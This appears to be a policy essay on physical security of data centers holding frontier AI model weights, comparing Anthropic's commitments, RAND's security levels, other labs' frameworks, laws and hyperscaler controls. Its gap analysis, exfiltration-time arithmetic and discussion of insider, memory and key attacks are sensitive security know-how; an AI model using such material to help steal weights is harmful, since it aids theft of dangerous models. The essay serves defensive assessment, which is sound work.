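It is unclear whether Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider includes data center technicians. The definition covers insiders who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A cloud provider's technician can get a work order to open a server that runs Claude, so, read literally, the definition includes her and places her outside ASL-3's scope. Anthropic could reply that "access" means permission to use the system, not to repair it, which would make her a basic insider and therefore within scope. The company should clarify the definition, because technicians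 are among the people best placed to carry out the memory attacks of 2025 and 2026.

### What ASL-3 requires of a building

Anthropic lists physical attacks among the six main routes to its weights, but its examples are about offices, not data centers. Intruders might break in to steal devices or hide surveillance equipment, or might coerce an employee. The physical controls it describes are layered office security, monitoring, guest management and secure destruction of storage media.

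Third-party partners have to apply "equivalent security controls". Anthropic lists nine kinds, including multi-factor authentication, separation between systems, audit logs, penetration testing and protection against insiders. None specifically covers guards, locks or cameras, although penetration testing and insider protection could include protecting a building.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan to search its premises for listening devices and intruders and to have testers attempt physical break-ins. These measures resemble RAND's requirements for SL3, but Anthropic's May 2025 account of ASL-3 doesn't mention them. Anthropic may have adopted them anyway, since the account covers only some of more than 100 new controls.

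The strongest controls in the account are digital. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, as RAND recommends at SL4. These controls are good defenses against a hacker or a dishonest researcher, but they don't stop a technician who attaches a device to a server, because she doesn't need the system's permission and may carry the captured data out by hand.

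*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic probably can't watch the cameras at its providers' sites or see tamper-proof records of who has touched the machines. Anthropic could instead supervise its providers through contracts, audit reports and tests, as other cloud customers do. But the audits have the limits described earlier, and the post is right that outsiders can't confirm that partners' buildings meet the standard.

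### Version 3 and its recommendations for the industry

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own security plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
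| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Probably security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
| Automate or greatly speed up research in fields such as AI or weapons | Ambitious security research projects and much wider monitoring of AI development | Probably security roughly at RAND's SL4 |

Anthropic says it can't commit to the last column unilaterally. Under earlier versions of the policy, it promised to keep its own models' risks acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe.

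That is a serious argument about pausing but a weaker one about physical security, because a developer can add guards or stop unescorted visits without halting its research. Much of what SL3 and SL4 require of a data center would add expense more than it would slow research. At the top of RAND's scale, however, isolated networks and two-person rules do slow researchers down, which links physical security to the question of pausing.

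The main text of the policy sets no requirements for buildings. It includes RAND's physical rules only indirectly, by referring to SL4, and only as a recommendation. That recommendation depends on which attackers remain outside a credible system of AI governance. Developers wouldn't need to defend their weights against a rival developer or state that had joined such a system.

### The roadmap's new goal for data centers

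Anthropic sets more concrete aims in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it calls ambitious but doesn't treat as firm commitments. On October 19, 2026, Anthropic (2026) added data center physical security to a broad goal of improving security across the company, citing the growth of its own data centers as one reason. It aims to achieve "a strong majority" of the listed improvements by July 1, 2027. It redacts parts of the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders may not be able to tell which improvements it has achieved.

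A separate project shows that physical security has had a lower priority than network security. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan for a very small simulation of how the company would work under extreme security, with isolated networks, limited remote connections and "commensurate physical security controls". In May the company postponed the first phase from May 15 to September 30 and doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

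By October it was more optimistic. It had built prototype environments to measure how much productivity the restrictions would cost, and it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. But it had not focused on the physical controls, "in favor of other work". Leaving them until later is reasonable in a productivity test, since researchers notice a missing internet connection more than a stronger wall. In a real facility it would be a mistake, because isolating the network gives a thief more reason to come to the building.

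Anthropic could also have a model that, by its own standard, warrants SL4 before it has finished improving the data centers. It recommends roughly SL4 for the industry once AI can automate the work of large research teams, which it considers plausible as soon as early 2027. The new data center goal isn't due until July. The company expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by the time AI has that capability, but the examples it lists don't include the broad security goal.

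### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly in its Frontier Safety Framework. Nevo criticized the 2025 edition for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 doesn't cover attacks by crime syndicates or insiders. That edition recommended higher levels, up to SL4, for models that could speed up or automate AI research.

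Google DeepMind's framework refers to RAND's security levels, which include physical requirements such as guards and restricted entry at SL2. But it uses the levels as a general guide, so a building could miss some measures without clearly breaking the framework. Google's published server-floor controls already exceed SL2 in several respects, so the low target is less worrying for its buildings than for its defenses against insiders.

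OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't use RAND's levels. Nevo objected that the 2025 edition made no commitment to concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that could significantly increase the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. That edition mentions data center security as one layer of a broader defense but doesn't specify how strong it should be. A clear minimum would be especially useful to OpenAI because it depends on several operators. Oracle or Crusoe could then price the same requirement into each contract.

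Nevo gives two reasons why developers promise so little. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals its model, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. Neither reason implies that developers are careless. Theft would harm a developer greatly, but it could harm everyone else much more.

### How secure the laboratories are

There is no public audit of any developer against RAND's levels. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart gave a personal estimate that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. She thought a few very advanced ones might have some SL4 measures, while others seemed much further behind.

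Her estimate is useful because she works with security staff at these companies, but it is one person's impression and more than a year old. It also covers whole companies rather than their buildings, and she didn't name the laboratories at each level. A developer that rents from a hyperscaler could have SL3 physical security but SL2 controls on its accounts, or the reverse.

Thiergart also said that some researchers still had weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common. RAND's SL2 allows weights only on servers, so a company where this happens hasn't fully reached even SL2.

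### Laws and government plans

Public rules differ in whether they bind developers and in whether they mention buildings at all.

| Rule or plan | Does it bind? | Does it set a physical requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Only a general one |
| EU code of practice | No, developers choose whether to sign | Yes, restricted access and regular inspections |
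| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large developers of leading models | No |
| UK critical national infrastructure status | The status alone creates no duty | No |
| US AI Action Plan | No | No, but it calls for standards for government sites |

#### The European Union

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The word "adequate" is vague enough that almost any building could qualify. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement by requesting information and imposing fines.

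The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter covers unreleased weights and is much more specific than the Act. Under the chapter, developers should limit physical access to data centers to people who need it, and regularly inspect the sites for unauthorized people and devices. They should also defend against insiders and non-state outside attackers.

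These measures resemble RAND's SL3, but the code sets no response time for guards and no interval for inspections, so one inspection a year could count as regular. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and xAI signed the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act.

#### California

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how developers protect unreleased weights from unauthorized copying or changes by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't specify guards, walls or access controls.

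As with SOC 2, the company writes the controls that others hold it to, which gives it an incentive to make vague promises. Anthropic handles the law's requirements in separate compliance documents, so its scaling policy doesn't list all of its legal obligations.

#### The United Kingdom

The British government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This gives operators closer contact with the government and more support in an emergency, but doesn't require them to strengthen their buildings. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would place duties on data centers of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. The bill is mainly meant to keep essential services secure and running, not to prevent the theft of AI models.

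#### The United States

In *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, Lee (2025) found that the US government had mostly treated AI data centers as ordinary critical infrastructure, without separate security requirements. President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure focused heavily on energy, and President Trump revoked it six months later. Lee recommends that the government reward operators for meeting technical and corporate security standards.

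Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers used by military and intelligence agencies. Commercial developers could benefit from adopting the standards later, but the plan doesn't require them to.

Nevo proposes that the government go further and pay for small secure facilities for running models, then for full-scale SL5 sites. The government would own these sites and run them with private partners, much as it does the Department of Energy's national laboratories. He expects the full program to cost tens of billions of dollars. A total below $53 billion would be less than a tenth of Anthropic's reported leasing deals.

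In *Security*, Thiergart suggested a cheaper approach, offering developers lower electricity prices or exemptions from building regulations if they reach a certain security level. This would suit companies that badly need power and fast construction, but the government would first need a reliable way to verify the level.

Under Nevo's proposal, the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command would attack strategically important AI systems every quarter as a foreign state might, using hacking, physical intrusion and real insider credentials. Operators would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. Such a test would give much better evidence about a building's security than the developer's own description, but none of the rules now in force requires one.

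## Hyperscaler practice measured against the weight-protection levels

There is no public audit of any developer against RAND's levels, so the best substitute is to compare the levels with what data center operators say they do. Of the three hyperscalers, Microsoft describes its physical controls in the most detail, so the grades in the table are based on its account.

"Documented" means the account covers what RAND adds at that level, "partly" means it covers some of it, and "not public" means only that the account doesn't mention it. A dash means RAND has no requirement for that control up to that level. Where a level adds nothing to a control, the mark from the level below carries over.

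| Control | Microsoft's published practice | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Continuous fence, defined access point, patrols, staffed entrance | Documented | Partly | Not public | Not public |
| Entry | Approved, time-limited access; two factors, one of them biometric | Documented | Documented | Partly | Not public |
| Escort | Visitors always escorted | Documented | Documented | Partly | Partly |
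| Device control | Approved devices only; metal screening in and out | – | – | Partly | Not public |
| Sweeps | Patrols and walkthroughs; interval not stated | – | Partly | Partly | Not public |
| Logging | Electronic record of requests, entries and exits | Documented | Documented | Partly | Partly |
| Emissions | Nothing described | – | – | Not public | Not public |
| Alarm response | Round-the-clock monitoring; no response time | – | – | – | Not public |
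| Independent testing | Outside audits; no break-in tests described | Partly | Not public | Not public | Not public |

At SL2, Microsoft's account of its physical security covers four of the five controls for which RAND sets a requirement, and an outside audit partly covers the fifth. At SL4, the account fully covers none. Google and AWS would score somewhat differently. For example, Google's alarmed rack enclosures are a form of device control that Microsoft doesn't describe.

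### The rows that decide the outcome

Whether a Microsoft site reaches SL3 depends mainly on sweeps and testing. Guards patrol the building and grounds, which could satisfy RAND's requirement for frequent intruder sweeps if the patrols happen often enough. But a guard looking for people is unlikely to notice a small device behind a rack, and Microsoft doesn't mention searches for hidden devices.

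RAND also calls for physical break-in tests at SL3, which FedRAMP's High baseline doesn't require. Equinix's unannounced intrusion tests suggest such testing is feasible at a commercial site. Both measures cost little compared with construction, and an operator could start them within weeks.

RAND requires a developer claiming SL3 to validate that any supplier whose staff could reach sensitive material has security in line with the developer's own. The developer can't rely on a supplier's web page for this, so a large customer should ask for the sweep schedule and the test results under a non-disclosure agreement.

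RAND's SL3 rule bars a building's owner from handling its physical security. Read literally, this excludes a campus that a cloud company owns, guards and rents to an AI developer. RAND probably had ordinary landlords in mind, and a hyperscaler's security department is presumably as professional as most firms a developer could hire. Google avoids the problem when it runs its own models in its own buildings.

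Third-party access is the main obstacle to meeting SL4, more than any missing fence or camera. RAND calls for a clear policy that third parties never get access to the protected setup. Microsoft's access procedures cover its employees, contractors and visitors, all of whom are third parties to a developer that rents from Microsoft. To follow the rule strictly, the developer would need its own locked room, entered only by its own technicians. This requirement supports RAND's doubt that a standard cloud service can meet SL4.

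SL5 adds the rules for classified rooms, including shielding, continuous walls and a guard response within minutes. An operator could speed up its guard response by adding posts, but shielding an ordinary hall would require construction work.

### Not disclosed is different from absent

When an operator doesn't publish its search schedules or response times, a customer can infer almost nothing about whether those controls exist. The operator may be keeping the dates of monthly searches private, or it may be hiding that it never searches its halls.

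Ordinary data center halls probably lack shielding against stray signals, though Microsoft's regions for classified work may have it. An operator could mention shielding without helping a spy much, and it would impress some customers, so operators' silence is some evidence that they don't have it. Stronger evidence is that no FedRAMP baseline requires this protection, so most cloud customers have never asked for it.

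In the escort row, the published practice differs from RAND's requirement. At SL5, RAND requires that nobody work on the system alone. Microsoft requires escorts for visitors but apparently lets authorized staff move alone through their approved areas. A developer can reasonably assume that the stricter rule doesn't apply unless it has negotiated for that rule.

A documented control can also fail. RAND cites activists who broke into the systems of Verkada, a security camera company, and accessed live feeds and video archives. They did not use this access for a burglary, but RAND notes that someone could use such access to find blind spots or disable cameras.

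Microsoft's internal records could fill in many of the open cells. Microsoft says its security team investigates the root cause of each security event and writes a report that includes any corrective action. If the reports include times, a developer could use a year of them to calculate how long guards took to reach alarms, which would be much better evidence than a written target.

### How long it takes to steal two terabytes

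Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and stores each in two bytes. Its weights take up 2 terabytes (TB), which fits on one drive. Through a network link capped at 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s), a thief would need:

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 185 days

A theft that takes half a year gives the security team many chances to notice it, but the thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that models still perform decently with only four bits per parameter. Many models also consist partly of specialized components called experts, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

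The next table compares these smaller thefts under two network limits. The 25 kilobits per second (kbit/s) limit corresponds to RAND's example for SL4, which allows data equal to 5 percent of the weights' size to leave each year. The last column assumes that someone inside the building can write to a drive at 1 gigabyte (GB) per second.

| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 Mbit/s | At 25 kbit/s | Onto a drive |
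|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2 TB | 185 days | 20 years | 33 minutes |
| Four bits per parameter | 500 GB | 46 days | 5 years | 8 minutes |
| A quarter of the four-bit version | 125 GB | 12 days | 15 months | 2 minutes |

A cap of 1 Mbit/s is about 40 times looser than RAND's example and would let almost two full copies of the model out in a year. A thief who wanted to send a smaller, compressed version would first need control of a machine that can read the weights.

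RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were an extremely useful defense and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely restrict that work. The arithmetic supports the first group if the data that has to leave is small compared with the weights. Thiergart and colleagues make the same assumption and call for other controls where it doesn't hold.

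#### Why a network limit makes the building more important

Tighter limits lengthen the times in both network columns but not in the last column. Suppose a thief has a 10 percent chance of success over the network and a 2 percent chance through the building. If a strict cap reduces the network chance to 1 percent, a sensible thief would switch from the network to the building.

The cap is still well worth having because it lowers the thief's best chance from 10 percent to 2 percent. But further spending on the network would barely help, since the thief no longer relies on it, so the next dollar should go to securing the building. These percentages are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever one route becomes much harder than the others.

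States have already responded to isolated networks this way. RAND cites a report that a mechanic carried Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, into the site on a USB device. The operation reportedly used several front companies to get him there. RAND also cites a count of 17 malware families that used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years, all with suspected links to states.

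#### What encryption at rest changes

The 2 TB drive in the example is of little use to a thief if it holds only encrypted data. But the key is small enough to send out over even the slowest link in the table in under a second.

Encryption therefore makes the key system and the machines running the model more attractive targets than the storage shelves. RAND lists an older attack in which researchers recovered keys by freezing a computer's memory, as well as newer attacks on the protected chips that hold keys. At SL5, RAND forbids any backup method for recovering a lost key, because a thief could exploit it too. A developer that follows this rule and loses the key can permanently lose its own data.

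### The case that current practice is enough

Defenders of current practice can argue that a break-in is an inefficient way to steal software. A hacker can attack from another country and try again after a failure, while a burglar may be arrested. According to RAND, almost 12 percent of more than 20,000 reported US data breaches involved some physical element, so most thieves evidently succeed without one.

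That figure is reasonable evidence about ordinary data theft but limited evidence about theft of model weights. It depends on how the compilers defined a physical element, and most of the victims had no strict limit on how much data could leave. Remote attacks also take little effort partly because they work, and their advantage over physical attacks shrinks once a developer makes them difficult.

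Using an insider takes fewer resources than breaking in, but that doesn't help the defenders much, because a bribed technician can pass the fence, badge reader and iris scanner. RAND points out that states can use agents they trained long before choosing a target, so placing one may take fewer resources than it seems. Data centers can physically defend against this route by better controlling who enters and what they do inside.

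A stronger argument is that a hyperscaler can spread the cost of guards, a control room and custom hardware over many customers. A small developer that built its own data center would probably guard it less well. RAND agrees that organizations at the lower levels gain a lot just by using modern cloud platforms.

But a hyperscaler buys the security that most of its customers need, and few of them expect a top-priority operation by a foreign state. A larger company also has more sites, contractors and badges. RAND notes that severe breaches have hit organizations that invest heavily in security, including Google, Microsoft and US intelligence agencies. Those examples show that a large budget doesn't guarantee adequate defenses, though they don't show that these organizations' data centers are weak.

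Another argument is that no public case exists of someone stealing model weights in a break-in. Confirming this would require searching court files and incident reports in several countries, so it is best treated as an assumption. Even if true, it is weak evidence. If five developers each had a 5 percent chance per year of losing weights this way, the chance of no theft in three years would be 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 percent. If only half of such thefts became public, the chance of no known case would be about 68 percent.

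The assumption is less reassuring because thefts don't always come to light. RAND warns that most advanced attackers stay inside a system for years before anyone discovers them. Weights have also become more valuable as models have improved, so the record so far is a poor guide to the next few years.

### The case that it is not

On the other side, RAND cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure, and concludes that the requirements and resources in those sectors don't consistently protect against foreign states. A data center that is as secure as a power plant may therefore not be secure enough.

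This evidence is stronger on whether a state could steal weights than on whether it would try. A state that can train a nearly equal model has less reason to steal one, especially if getting caught would provoke retaliation. It may also be able to imitate a model by training its own on the original's answers, a method called distillation. Stealing the weights becomes more attractive when the model isn't publicly available or is far ahead of what the state can build, and models that automate AI research could meet both conditions.

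The premise that chips are vulnerable to physical attack is better supported. In 2025 and 2026, researchers attacked server processors whose makers don't promise protection against such methods, and Thiergart and colleagues report that makers of commercial AI accelerators don't promise it either.

The most practical attacks also needed control of the server's software. This is a real obstacle for a criminal gang but much less of one for a state that employs both hackers and agents who can pose as technicians.

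The premise that the number of authorized people matters has the widest support. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts about protecting research know-how and found the same agreement about insiders that RAND had found for weights. Colleagues help to catch some insiders. RAND notes that in almost 40 percent of the cases in a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. But about 60 percent of the cases had no such warning on record, and the study couldn't include anyone who was never caught.

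The number of people who can reach a particular developer's machines is rarely public. A hall with 30 carefully supervised technicians may also be safer than a hall with ten poorly supervised ones. The premise is therefore a good reason to demand the access list and the supervision rules, but it does not prove that every hyperscale site fails.

Retrofit time matters for only some upgrades. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise investing early in shielding and other physical infrastructure. A developer that discovers it needs SL5 after its data halls are full will probably have to move the model or accept weaker protection for years.

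Most of the visible gap at SL3 consists of missing measures that don't require construction, such as break-in tests, device searches and two-person repairs. Long construction times therefore don't justify leaving it open.

#### Why experts still disagree

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts' backgrounds affected their views on advanced physical measures. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that shielding, soundproofing and specially built compartments were necessary or worth the cost, but most from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against states.

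Intelligence professionals may know of secret attacks that justify their view. They may also be accustomed to budgets and working conditions that a company couldn't accept. Outsiders can't tell how much each explains their view, because the relevant cases are mostly classified.

The disagreement was also about research know-how, not weights. For weights, shielding mainly protects the encryption keys and soundproofing adds little, so a developer with a limited budget should probably pay for supervision and tamper-resistant hardware before soundproofing.

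### Three ways to upgrade

A developer that wants more than ordinary cloud security can build an enclave inside an existing site, use a dedicated building, or work with the government on a facility built to classified standards. The levels in the table are rough judgments because nobody has published a test of any of these options against the attackers RAND describes.

| | Enclave in an ordinary site | Dedicated building | Government-grade facility |
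|---|---|---|---|
| What is separate | Room, network and access list | The whole building, possibly with its own power and cooling | The whole facility, with cleared staff |
| What it still shares | Fence, loading dock, utilities and some guards | Perhaps a campus and a power supply | Little |
| Plausible level | SL3, perhaps SL4 | SL4, or SL5 if designed for it | SL5 |
| Time needed | Weeks for new rules, longer for construction | Usually years | Years, including vetting |
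| Best use | A few copies of a sensitive model | Training or large-scale use | Government work and the most dangerous models |
| Main weakness | People and systems outside the room | High cost | Poor fit with open research and public services |

#### An enclave inside an ordinary site

An enclave inside an existing data center is the quickest option because the site already has power, guards and a fence. RAND's SL4 and the SL5 draft both allow the protected area to share a site with ordinary areas. Microsoft says its cameras cover cages and locked cabinets, so some of its equipment already has a separate enclosure.

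The main benefit of an enclave is a shorter access list. If only 40 of a site's 600 badge holders can enter it, any of the other 560 would need an accomplice or a way through another barrier to get in. The operator can also search one room far more thoroughly than a whole campus.

An enclave's weak point is the systems it shares with the rest of the site. RAND notes that the hackers who stole financial data on 110 million customers of the retailer Target got into its network through the heating and cooling system. An enclave's cooling controls should therefore not be connected to the network that holds the weights. Its builders also have to seal the pipes and cables that enter it from the rest of the site.

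An enclave is better suited to a model used by a few researchers than to one that serves millions of people, because the second needs so many machines that the enclave would grow to fill the site. RAND proposed sealed devices for such public services at SL5, but in 2024 it knew of none that existed, so a developer can't plan on buying them.

#### A dedicated building

A dedicated building has no other customers, so the developer can set one strict rule for everyone inside. The architect can also plan the loading dock, guard posts, server halls and any shielding together from the start.

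This option makes the most sense for a developer that already leases whole sites, as Anthropic does, because the extra cost is only the difference between an ordinary new building and a more secure one.

The people and chips inside a dedicated building still limit its security. It wouldn't reach SL5 with ordinary accelerators and privately vetted staff who work alone. It also puts many valuable targets at one site, so an attacker who recruits the right technician may gain more than at a mixed site.

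#### A government-grade facility

A government-grade facility offers official security clearances and help from counterintelligence agencies, which a company can't easily buy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that some measures at the highest protection levels may be impossible without government assistance. AWS's and Microsoft's classified regions suggest that this operating model is practical at some scale.

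For the most sensitive know-how, the measures in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include travel restrictions, on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work, which would be hard on a research company. A facility that only runs finished models, like the one RAND proposes, could avoid most of these restrictions, but a training facility would find that harder.

Government involvement might also protect a developer against foreign states while giving its own government more control over access to the model. That trade-off may be much more acceptable for a model that can help design weapons than for a general chatbot.

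A developer can use different options for different models and doesn't have to finish one before starting another. RAND generally recommends completing one level before paying for the next, but advises companies that must move up several levels within a few years to start early on the measures that take longest. Device searches, break-in tests and a shorter access list can start at a site already in use while the developer negotiates for shielded rooms and tamper-resistant chips at its next site.
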